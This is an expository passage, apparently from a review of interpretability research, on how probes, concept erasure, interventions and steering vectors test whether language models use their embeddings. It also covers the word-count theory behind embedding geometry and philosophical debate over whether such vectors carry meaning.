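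The theorem creates a problem for tests of necessity. Part of speech is surely associated with the next word, so an eraser that equalises the means overall may leave some part-of-speech information within groups of words, or remove other information about the next word. The damage to the model can then be too small or too large to reflect how much part of speech matters.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test which properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased each property from the last layer of BERT base and passed the changed embeddings to the part of the model that outputs a word. In the first experiment, the words were visible in the input, so BERT only had to reproduce them, which it did 94% of the time before any erasure. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as INLP had removed.

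| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Words right after erasure (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency type | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

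Probes identified the start and end of phrases with accuracy well above the 59% from always guessing the more common label, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. BERT therefore does not need linearly encoded information about these properties at this layer, though it might still use them earlier. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words and erased the properties from other layers, accuracy fell most at layers 5 and 7 for the start of a phrase and at layer 6 for the end.

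The result for dependency types is much weaker than the drop to 7.1% suggests. Removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions leaves only 30, and accuracy falls to 12.3% even when the removed directions are random. The coarse parts of speech provide better evidence, since random removal lowers accuracy by only 4 points and erasure lowers it by 32.

With the words hidden, erasing information about coarse parts of speech reduced BERT's accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions reduced it to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on function words. It dropped from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". We would expect this pattern if BERT had lost information about which kind of word belonged in a gap, so it supports the claim that the erased directions relate to parts of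 speech.

Elazar and colleagues also tested whether the model relies more on properties that probes predict more accurately. The rank correlation was close to zero, at about 0.09 in absolute value. But the test compared only six properties, too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and INLP removed a different number of directions for each property. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a probe can accurately predict a property the model doesn't need.

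Erasing a property from one layer may also understate its importance, because later layers can recover it. When Elazar and colleagues left the words visible and erased coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. INLP removes only linear information, and later layers can turn the remaining nonlinear information into a linear form, as the absolute value did in the example with classes A and B.

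### How the eraser affects the answer

Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with LEACE, with the words visible. INLP had done the most damage at layer 6, but LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 after subtracting the damage done by removing random dimensions. The peak at layer 6 therefore probably comes from INLP removing hundreds of dimensions rather than from the loss of part-of-speech information. Probes had found parts of speech easiest to decode in earlier layers, so the model may not depend most on a property at the layer where it is easiest to decode.

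To stop later layers from recovering a property, Belrose and colleagues fit an eraser to the first layer, run the changed embeddings through the next layer, fit another eraser there, and continue to the end. They call this concept scrubbing. For parts of speech, it gave these average prediction losses, in bits per byte of text (lower is better):

| Model | No change | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL |
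|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

SAL is an older eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between features. Both methods remove the linear information about parts of speech, but SAL does far more damage. Belrose and colleagues conclude that they would have overestimated the importance of parts of speech if they had used SAL alone.

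LEACE may also overestimate how much the model uses parts of speech. A model that ignored context and predicted each token from its frequency alone would have a loss of 2.66 on the Pythia test text. After scrubbing, the largest Pythia model has a higher loss than that, which is hard to explain by the removal of part-of-speech information alone. The random control is also a weak comparison. A random direction contains an average share of the embeddings' variance, but the directions that separate parts of speech may contain much more, so removing them would disturb the later layers more for that reason alone.

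### Giving a sentence another parse

Instead of erasing a property, researchers can change its value and see whether the output changes to match. Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, did this for parse trees in BERT, using sentences whose structure is ambiguous until a missing word settles it. For example, "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall" can continue in two ways:

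- "The man saw the girl, and the dog was tall", in which "the dog" alone is the subject of the missing verb.
- "The man saw the girl and the dog were tall", meaning that he saw that both were tall.

They adjusted the embeddings until a probe decoded one of the two trees from them, then ran the remaining layers to predict the missing word. If BERT uses the structure that the probe detects, adjusting the embeddings to match the second tree should make "were" more likely.

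The distance probe had three layers, whereas Hewitt and Manning's was linear. Using it to adjust the embeddings to the plural parse significantly raised the probability of plural words at layers 6 to 14, among others. From layer 4 to layer 21, this raised the probability more than adjusting them to the singular parse did. The results were similar for another kind of ambiguity, as in "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where an adverb fits only if the vet is the one who ran.

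These experiments go further than accuracy scores because the probe was trained only on tree distances, not on which verb form belongs to which tree. They also help separate syntax from word meaning, since the words are the same in both versions. But the distance probe may also respond to surface cues, so the adjustment could have changed some of those too.

Depth is easy to decode, but a depth probe didn't produce consistent changes. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks favour simpler probes, but here the more complex multi-layer distance probes found changes that affected the model more than those found by the linear one.

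Experiments like this are still uncommon. Graichen and colleagues found that only 19% of the studies in their review of syntax research intervened on the model.

### Pushing on an idle path

Changing a model's output by shifting its activations along a direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that such an intervention can work through a dormant pathway, a route to the output that is inactive on ordinary text.

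For example, in the model that chooses between "run" and "runs", the vector's third entry records whether the subject is plural but has no effect on the output, while the fourth affects the output but is always 0. The direction v = (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) combines the two entries. Projections onto v are 0.71 for plural subjects and −0.71 for singular ones, so a probe along v is always right.

Suppose we replace the plural embedding's component along v with the singular embedding's. The plural embedding changes from (1, 1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0, −1), and the score changes from 2 to −2, the normal score for a singular subject. The intervention produces this score even though, when the model runs normally, all the information about the subject reaches the output through the embedding's first two entries, which v doesn't include.

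Erasing v by projection makes it appear necessary too. Removing the component along v from the plural embedding gives (1, 1, 0.5, −0.5), which has a score of 0. The singular embedding also gets a score of 0, so the score no longer separates singular from plural. Even though the model never uses v, the direction passes the tests for decodability, necessity and ability to change the output.

Changing the two parts separately does reveal the mistake. Replacing the third entry doesn't change the score, and neither does replacing the fourth, because it is 0 in both cases. LEACE would also avoid the mistake. It moves embeddings only along the difference between class means, which is (2, 2, 2, 0) here, so it would leave the fourth entry unchanged.

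In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations that seem reasonable, and that the illusions reported in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. Features in a real network are usually spread over many entries, so a direction that the model uses could also have a part that later layers ignore. Finding such a part isn't enough to dismiss the direction. The invented example shows that a misleading direction is possible, but not that interventions usually find one.

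The evidence that a model normally uses a representation is strongest when researchers also trace how later parts of the model read it, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Steering without a readable answer

A direction can also steer a model when the right answer isn't readable from its embeddings. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studies function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as giving a word's opposite. Nadaf computed each vector by averaging embeddings at the end of prompts with worked examples of the task, then subtracting the average for prompts without examples. Nadaf then added this vector to the embedding at the end of a new prompt without examples.

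Nadaf used the logit lens to check whether the answer was already present in a model's embeddings. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to embeddings from earlier layers, which shows the words the model would rank as most likely if it skipped the layers in between. He counted an answer as decodable if, at the best layer, the correct word was among the ten most likely for more than 10% of the examples. He counted steering as successful if more than 10% of the steered answers were correct.

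Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. He expected to find answers that could be decoded but that steering couldn't produce, yet this happened in only three of the 72 combinations of task and model. In ten others, steering succeeded although the logit lens couldn't decode the answer at any layer. Nadaf calls this pattern universal, though it appeared in only those ten combinations. He also claims that steering was at least as accurate as the logit lens for every task on every model, which the three exceptions contradict.

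The logit lens can miss information that an embedding stores in another form. Nadaf therefore also trained a small neural network as a probe, with a control task to guard against memorisation. The probe found the answer in five of the ten cases, and no decoder he tried could find it in the other five.

These results make sense if the vector contains an instruction rather than the answer, as Nadaf suggests. When he passed vectors through the output layer, the words they favoured were incoherent, even for vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy. The vectors steered best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32. A vector meaning "give the opposite" could therefore act long before the model had computed "cold" as the opposite of "hot". Zhou's vectors similarly made a model switch from one fact in a list to another without containing either answer.

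The experiment also doesn't show that the instruction itself can't be decoded. Nadaf applied the logit lens to prompts without the added vector and looked for the answer rather than the task. A probe trained to tell prompts with examples of opposites from prompts without them might well succeed, since the function vector is the difference between the averages of two such groups.

After steering, the logit lens showed large changes in Mistral's middle layers but almost none in Llama's or Gemma's on the tasks where the answer had been unreadable. Someone monitoring Llama or Gemma only with the logit lens could therefore miss that a vector was steering the model.

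Being able to decode the behaviour itself does seem to help predict how reliably steering works. Braun found that steering a chat model was more reliable when the embeddings of positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction. This is compatible with Nadaf's result, because Braun measured whether the desired behaviour was separable, while Nadaf measured whether a particular answer was readable.

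### Sensitivity during training

Sensitivity to a direction and decodability can also follow different courses while a model is learning. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured both at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. They used the gradient of the prediction loss, which indicates how small changes to an embedding would affect the loss. If the share of the squared gradient that lies in the probe's subspace is π, and the subspace has k of the embedding's d dimensions, their measure starts from

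log₂ [π / (k/d)]

A random subspace with k of the d dimensions would be expected to contain k/d of the squared gradient. For 16 of 2,048 dimensions, that is about 0.8%. If a subspace of that size contains 6.25%, eight times as much, the value is 3. Wang and colleagues then subtract the value for a control task with random labels.

In the larger model, this measure for parts of speech peaked within the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and then declined, though it stayed positive. Decodability usually kept rising or levelled off. Probes at two points in training could therefore be about equally accurate even though their subspaces contained quite different shares of the loss's sensitivity.

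The measure doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds when it processes ordinary text, either. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, even one that ordinary text never produces, so the fourth entry in the "run" example would have a large gradient despite always being 0. The measure could also decline because the loss has become more sensitive to other directions, even if the model relies no less on parts of speech.

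## Why training on text produces this geometry

Word2vec and language models are trained only to predict words, so nothing in their training specifies a gender direction or a circular arrangement of months. For word2vec, researchers can derive some of this geometry from counts of how often words appear near each other. These derivations apply only partly to large language models.

### From word counts to dot products

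Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] = log [p(c | w) / p(c)]

Here p(w, c) is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of neighbouring words is w and c, and p(c | w) is the share of w's neighbours that are c. If "ski" and "December" appear together eight times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is log 8, or 2.08, while a pair that appears together half as often as it would by chance, such as "ski" and "August", has a PMI of −0.69.

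Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that word2vec's vectors approximate a table of these values. In training, word2vec has to tell each real neighbour of a word from k words drawn at random. Suppose "December" is a real neighbour of "ski" 80 times, chance would predict 10, and k is 5. "December" then also turns up about 50 times among the random words, so the best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is 80/130. Word2vec computes this probability as 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where x is the dot product of the two words' vectors. The best x is therefore log(80/50), or 0.47, which is log 8 − log 5. In general,

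v(w) · u(c) = PMI(w, c) − log k

The equation can hold for every pair at once only if the vectors have enough entries. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, while word2vec typically uses a few hundred entries per word, so training can only approximate the equation, and it fits frequent pairs more closely. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) compared word2vec's vectors for 10,000 common words with vectors computed from a PMI table and found a loose match, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.8.

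Why should a few hundred numbers per word come anywhere near such a large table? Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, answer with a model of how text arises. The topic of a text is a vector t of length 1 that drifts slowly, and word w appears with probability exp(t · v(w)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If topics point in all directions equally often and Z is about the same for each of them, then averaging over topics gives

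- p(w) ≈ exp(‖v(w)‖² / 2d) / Z
- p(w, w′) ≈ exp(‖v(w) + v(w′)‖² / 2d) / Z²

where d is the number of dimensions. Dividing the second probability by p(w) p(w′) and taking the logarithm leaves v(w) · v(w′) / d, so this dot product approximates the PMI even when the vocabulary is much larger than d. For Z to stay constant, the word vectors have to be spread evenly in all directions. Arora and colleagues found this to be fairly accurate for their own vectors, but Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, cite experiments in which word2vec's vectors were not evenly spread.

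### When the analogy arithmetic should work

Subtracting word2vec's equation for "man" from its equation for "king" cancels log k and p(c):

(v(king) − v(man)) · u(c) = log [p(c | king) / p(c | man)]

The same holds for "queen" and "woman". If the step from "man" to "king" equals the step from "woman" to "queen", then for every context word c,

p(c | king) / p(c | man) = p(c | queen) / p(c | woman)

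Ethayarajh and colleagues prove the converse. If the ratios match for every c, the steps are identical, provided that the equation holds exactly and the context vectors u(c) don't all lie in a smaller subspace.

Suppose "throne" makes up 2% of the words near "king" and 0.1% of those near "man", and 3% of the words near "queen" and 0.15% of those near "woman". Both ratios are 20, so the steps from "man" to "king" and from "woman" to "queen" both have a dot product of log 20, or 3.0, with u(throne), even though "throne" is more common near "queen" than near "king". But "bee" might be equally common near "king" and "man", and 50 times as common near "queen" as near "woman". The dot products with u(bee) are then 0 and 3.9, so the two steps can't be equal.

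This condition translates the geometry into a fact about text, but it doesn't explain why text would satisfy it. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) offers a reason. It assumes that words have several two-valued attributes, each of which multiplies the chance of two words appearing together by its own factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In a simplified case, let g be 1 for male words and −1 for female ones, let r be 1 for royal words and −1 for others, and let

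PMI = 0.5 g g′ + r r′

The vectors (0.71g, r) have these dot products. "King" is at (0.71, 1), "queen" at (−0.71, 1), "man" at (0.71, −1) and "woman" at (−0.71, −1), so moving from the male word to the female word is a step of (−1.41, 0) in both pairs. This gender direction exists because gender changes a word's neighbours in the same way whether or not the word is royal.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (Allen, 2022) gives another derivation, developed with Timothy Hospedales, that starts from paraphrases. If "king" appears in the same contexts as "man" and "royal" together, its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with a context word c is PMI(man, c) + PMI(royal, c) plus an error. The error is zero if "man" and "royal" are as strongly associated near c as they are elsewhere. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that the derivation comes without systematic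 evidence that real analogies fit it.

In their own theory, the squared distance between two words depends only on PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y), under further assumptions that include the word and context vectors having the same arrangement. All the pairs in a relation should then have the same value of this quantity. Across 14 kinds of analogy, accuracy was lower where the value varied more (a correlation of −0.70). But for randomly chosen pairs of words, the correlation between this quantity and distance was only moderate, at 0.50 in the predicted direction.

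When the question's own words were excluded as answers, vector arithmetic got 95.4% of common capitals right but only 9.2% of currencies. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on currencies to rare word pairs, for which word2vec's errors are larger. Countries and their capitals appeared together a median of about 3,400 times in Wikipedia, compared with 19 times for countries and their currencies. Frequency doesn't fully explain the results, because cities and their states appeared together even more often than countries and capitals, but accuracy on those pairs was 74.4%.

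Arora and colleagues point out that the error in approximating PMI by dot products is often larger than the gap between the best and second-best answers to an analogy, so it could in principle lead the method to choose the wrong answer. They argue that using few dimensions removes much of this error, which would also explain why low-dimensional embeddings do well on analogies.

### Why months lie on a ring

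Months and weekdays, which form circles instead of lining up along one direction, come from the same kind of table. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that in Wikipedia the PMI of two months depends mostly on the gap between them. March and April have about the same value as September and October. The mathematics is easier to follow with four seasons and these invented values:

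| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spring | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

To find vectors with these dot products, we look for lists of four numbers that the table merely rescales. Multiplying the table by (1, 0, −1, 0), for example, gives (3, 0, −3, 0), which is 3 times the list. The complete set is

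- (1, 1, 1, 1), which the table multiplies by 5
- (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which it multiplies by 3
- (1, −1, 1, −1), which it multiplies by 1

We scale each list to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its factor, which gives one coordinate for every season. The first coordinate is the same for all the seasons, so we can ignore it. The next two put winter at (1.22, 0), spring at (0, 1.22), summer at (−1.22, 0) and autumn at (0, −1.22), so the seasons form a ring. These numbers are the values of a cosine and a sine at each quarter of the year. The last coordinate is 0.5 for winter and summer and −0.5 for spring and autumn, which bends the ring into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found the same saddle for the months.

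A table whose entries depend only on the gap always has sines and cosines as its lists, but the entries determine which waves are largest. If winter had a value of 0 with spring and autumn and 1 with summer, the alternating list would have the largest factor apart from the constant list, and a plot of the two main components would put spring and autumn at the same point. A visible ring therefore also requires that words for nearby times appear together more often than words for distant times. In Wikipedia, the values for months fall roughly exponentially with the gap, which makes the once-a-year wave the largest.

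Historical years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve. The slowest wave rises once over the whole period and puts the years in order. The next bends the line into a horseshoe, and faster waves add ripples. The curve for Wikipedia's years has kinks at the two world wars because the many articles about them disturb the regular pattern.

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with embeddings from Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months formed a ring and the years formed a curve of the predicted shape. But Gemma's embeddings also contain patterns unrelated to time. For example, 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar vectors because Gemma splits years into digits. The theory also typically fails to predict the absolute size of the waves, even for static embeddings.

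The theory gives each word a single vector, so it also can't describe how context corrects the position of "May". In static embeddings, "May" lies off the ring because it is also a verb. The researchers left it out when computing the main components. In Gemma, "May" alone stays out of place through all the layers, but with the prompt about months it moves towards the ring from layer to layer.

The ring doesn't depend on how often the months appear with one another. Karkada and colleagues set the values for all pairs of months to 0, as if months appeared together only by chance, and computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a ring in the right order. They attribute this to the many other seasonal words. For example, "ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more with "August". A table with only the twelve months and ten seasonal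 words was enough to recover the order, but a table with the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

The table has rows only for words, so this account doesn't require anything to lie between neighbouring points on a ring. That makes it compatible with Gupta and colleagues' evidence that a model's weekdays behave like seven separate states.

### Maps from word counts

Places that are close together tend to appear in the same texts. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan reported that such patterns in newspapers are enough to estimate cities' rough locations. Karkada and colleagues found that static embeddings trained on Wikipedia reflect the geography of the 48 contiguous US states. They calculated the main components that would result if the PMI of two states depended only on the distance between them. These components vary gradually across the map, as did the corresponding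 ones in the static embeddings, in Gemma 2 2B and in EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that represents whole texts as vectors. They compared the components by eye, and for Gemma they omitted the largest one, which mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

A linear probe can recover a coordinate by adding up several such waves. For evenly spaced words, Karkada and colleagues prove that the probe's squared error stays within a limit that shrinks as the probe uses more components. Halving the limit takes about twice as many components for a timeline and about four times as many for a map. This explains why probes can decode years and locations from relatively few components.

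Probes can decode latitude and longitude from Llama 2, but the model could have learned only which names appear in similar texts, without working out a map by combining facts such as "Bergen is west of Oslo". A fair baseline is therefore a probe on embeddings made from word counts, and only the improvement over that baseline needs another explanation. A more demanding test would describe an invented town in the prompt, say 100 kilometres north of Rome, and check whether the probe decodes the right coordinates from its embedding. Word counts from the training text couldn't supply those coordinates, because the town doesn't appear there.

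### Models that predict the next word

Word2vec's equation doesn't apply to a transformer, which computes a new vector for every context. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that transformers learn how often pairs of words occur together before more complex patterns, so later learning may build on the geometry those pairs produce. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) starts from next-word prediction instead. In its model, every word is a combination of yes–no concepts, and a context determines some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open.

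Jiang and colleagues give two arguments, both based on the output formula that Park and colleagues also used. In that formula, the log odds of "queen" over "king" equal the dot product of λ(x), the last-layer vector for the context x, with the step from "king" to "queen" in the output vectors. If the odds of "queen" over "king" equal the odds of "woman" over "man" in every context that leaves gender open, then the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" have the same dot product with every such λ(x). The two steps can therefore differ only in directions perpendicular to all of these λ(x). This condition on the odds is a counterpart of the ratio condition for word2vec, and Jiang and colleagues accept that it is too strict for real language.

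The other argument concerns contexts that determine the gender. After "She was crowned", "king" should be far less likely than "queen", so the dot product should be very large. Many steps could achieve this, but gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's weights, tends towards one direction.

For example, let λ(x) be (1, 0) in contexts that require a female word and (−1, 0) in those that require a male one. Suppose the step from "king" to "queen" starts at (0, 1) and the step from "man" to "woman" starts at the opposite, (0, −1). Training increases the first entry of both steps and never changes the second. When the steps reach (5, 1) and (5, −1), their cosine is 0.92, and at (10, 1) and (10, −1) it is 0.98. The steps become nearly parallel even though training never compares them with each other. But the gradient shrinks as the predictions improve, so in this example going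 from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as long as going from 0 to 5.

The proof covers only a simplified part of training. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the steps for the same concept became nearly parallel, with average cosines of 0.97 or more. Jiang and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B on pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages. The average difference between French and Spanish contexts aligned better with the difference between French and Spanish words than with unrelated concepts, though the cosines were much lower than in the simulations. They take this as strong support for the theory. However, a model that continues French text in French must have a larger dot product between French contexts and French words, so some alignment should appear whether or not their account of training is right.

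These guarantees, like Park and colleagues' theorems, apply only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out. The theory also assumes that the model can give each context any vector, as if from a lookup table, so it doesn't explain how a transformer computes that vector. One layer could scramble a concept and the next unscramble it without affecting the formula. Because each layer adds to the same running vector, earlier layers might share some of the final geometry, but neither argument proves this.

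### Trees in the middle layers

None of these accounts explains why distances in the middle layers match parse trees. A PMI table gives only average associations between words, so it can't capture the structure of a particular sentence. The theory of next-word prediction allows a different vector for each context, but only at the last layer, and the structural probe works best in the middle layers. Karkada and colleagues say their theory also doesn't explain the geometry of hierarchical categories, such as mammals within animals.

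Wang and colleagues tracked 12 properties in two Pythia models during training, including a word's depth in the parse tree and the type of link to its head. For 11 of the properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one, the prediction loss became especially sensitive to the directions representing a property before that property's decodability rose fastest. Learning to predict words may therefore help to create these representations, but the timing doesn't explain why a parse tree would be represented as squared distances.

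## Whether the geometry of embeddings amounts to meaning

A text-only model derives its vector for "coconut" entirely from sentences about coconuts. Researchers disagree about whether such a vector can mean coconut, or mean anything at all. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

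Understanding may require more than meaningful vectors. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask only whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world, independently of how people interpret its output. They don't claim that such a model would understand language or have a mind.

### The argument from relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models already capture important aspects of meaning. In outline:

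1. The geometry of a model's embeddings preserves relations among concepts.
2. A concept's meaning consists at least partly in its relations to other concepts.
3. Therefore, the geometry carries at least part of the meaning.

One of their examples is the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps that intelligent ants make out of pheromones. Nobody has considered every possible stamp in advance, so the set of things the word refers to can't determine the concept. Other phrases, such as "aphid-sized accordion", are meaningful but refer to nothing that exists. The stamps share a role, which is that you pay for one and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. Philosophers call the view that such roles determine meaning conceptual role theory.

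The examples show that a phrase can have meaning without a referent, but "aphid" and "accordion" both refer to something. Relations may contribute to meaning only when some of the related concepts are already connected to the world. Similarly, the equations x = y + 2 and z = 2y determine all three values only once we know one of them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that even inferentialism, which explains meaning through inferences between sentences, requires some interaction with the world.

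The claim about geometry is also only partly true. Piantadosi and Hill point out that embeddings reproduce scales such as "safe" to "dangerous", and that researchers have aligned the word vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them without a dictionary. But a word's conceptual role includes the inferences it supports, and distances often leave these out. The vectors for "hot" and "cold" are close together, although calling soup hot implies that it isn't cold. Relation maps recover some of the more specific relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, but not others.

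Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring conceptual roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the motion of the moon, since people's concepts produced the text just as gravity produced the motion. They also cite a 1980 result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a single quantity measured over time. This shows that a narrow record can contain a lot of information about its source, but not that learning to predict words recovers that information.

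### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 thought experiment is meant to show that relations between words aren't enough for meaning. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, which knows no English, listens in and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and replies to one speaker in place of the other. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never connected the signal "coconut" with the fruit, and it couldn't pick out a coconut from a pile of objects. Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

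They also expected the octopus to fail when asked something unfamiliar, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and they assume a version of the story in which the islanders might never notice the switch. In that version, the argument can't rely on failures in conversation and has to rest on what the octopus's signals mean.

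Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. They compare it to people who didn't know that water is H₂O, for whom "water" still had a meaning. However, those people lacked a description of something they could point to and had drunk all their lives, whereas the octopus has descriptions of coconuts but no contact with them.

### Matching vectors with the world

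Anders Søgaard gave a more ambitious reply in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023). He argues that co-occurrence patterns are stable across languages and senses because language use reflects the world, and that these patterns are enough to establish what words refer to.

For example, suppose the octopus's vectors for "red" and "orange" are 1 apart, those for "orange" and "green" 3 apart, and those for "red" and "green" 4 apart. The octopus is then shown three lamps, and to its eyes A and B differ by 4, B and C by 1, and A and C by 3. These distances match only if A is green, B is red and C is orange, so the octopus can work out which lamp is red without being told.

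Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors for colour words in BERT and two related models with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances correspond to perceived differences. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) describes the match as modest but statistically significant.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe another experiment, in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 the numerical codes for a few colours, and it predicted the codes for others well. It also learned to use words for directions in small text grids, even when the researchers rotated the grids. GPT-3 evidently encoded how the directions relate to one another. But if it can fit the same words to a rotated grid, it relies on the examples in the prompt, not the relations alone, to determine which way is north.

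The ring of months has a similar ambiguity. On a perfect ring, we can rotate the months by any number of places or reverse their order without changing any distance. Twelve rotations, each in two orders, give 24 equally good ways to match the words with the actual months. Adding words such as "ski" can rule out some of these, but only if the larger arrangement is less symmetrical or we already know what "ski" refers to.

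Researchers have also compared whole vector spaces. Coelho Mollo and Millière report a study in which linear maps connected the spaces of 12 language models with those of 14 models trained only on images. Larger models matched more closely. In *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison with the human brain. They turned brain scans of people reading or listening to stories into one vector per word, fitted a map from brain vectors to model vectors on about 950 words, and tested it on other words. For a story with 1,291 different words, the right word was among the ten nearest to the mapped vector up to about 25% of the time, compared with 6.4% for fastText's static embeddings and 0.8% for guessing.

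One of their methods, Procrustes analysis, allows only rotations and reflections, which can't change the distances between vectors, so the map can't have created the matching arrangement. Even so, the experiment compares a model's responses to words with people's responses to the same words, so it doesn't directly connect "coconut" with coconuts. All these maps were also fitted to known pairs, unlike the octopus's assignment of colours to lamps.

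### Newman's objection

Even a perfect match between two structures can show very little. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised this problem for Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. For example, we could label a spoon, a fork and a knife "red", "orange" and "green" in any order, and define the "clash" between two pieces of cutlery as the distance between the vectors for their labels. The cutlery would then have exactly the same structure, measured by clash, as the colour words.

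This works for any set with enough members, because a relation in logic is just a list of which things go together, and we can write any list we need. If shared structure were sufficient for meaning, "red" would mean the spoon as much as it means the colour.

Li and colleagues agree that it is trivial to say that some relation produces a match. The comparison with CIELAB isn't trivial, because the differences between colours were known independently of the language models, and the vectors might not have matched them. The match is therefore a substantive empirical finding, but it doesn't justify inferring that the vectors have meaning. The researchers chose perceived colour difference as the relation, and nothing in the geometry favours it over another relation, such as how much the colours clash.

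Williams adds that a model's geometry could match the world only because it matches something else that does. Words for similar colours appear in similar sentences, so BERT's vectors may match how people write about colours, which in turn matches the colours. If the match with the text explains everything BERT does, there is no need to say that its vectors represent the colours themselves.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) suggests testing cases where content and text statistics predict different responses. A system that represents content should respond according to the content. The paper argues that language models can fail this test, citing experiments from 2024 in which their responses to the choice and order of words tracked text statistics rather than logic. Those experiments concern reasoning, however, and a model could represent colours well while reasoning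 badly.

According to Williams, philosophers who explain representation through shared structure broadly agree that the system must also use the structure for some task, and that its success must depend on how accurate the structure is. Place cells in a rat's brain are the standard example. Each cell is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these links to find the shortest way to a goal. A distorted map would then send the rat the wrong way, which explains why the cells represent places and not some other set of things with the same structure.

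Williams takes seriously the possibility that language models meet this requirement. But their tasks pose a problem, because a text-only model succeeds by producing the right text, unlike a rat, which has to reach food.

### What causes and training add

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to supply what structure lacks. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for an internal state to be about something:

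- The state carries information about the thing because of how the two are causally connected.
- Evolution, learning or training has selected the state for carrying this information.

Smoke meets the first condition with respect to fire, but it doesn't represent fire, because nothing selected it for that purpose. Selection also makes error possible. A correlation can fail without anything being mistaken, but some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent the scene if they fire when no edge is there.

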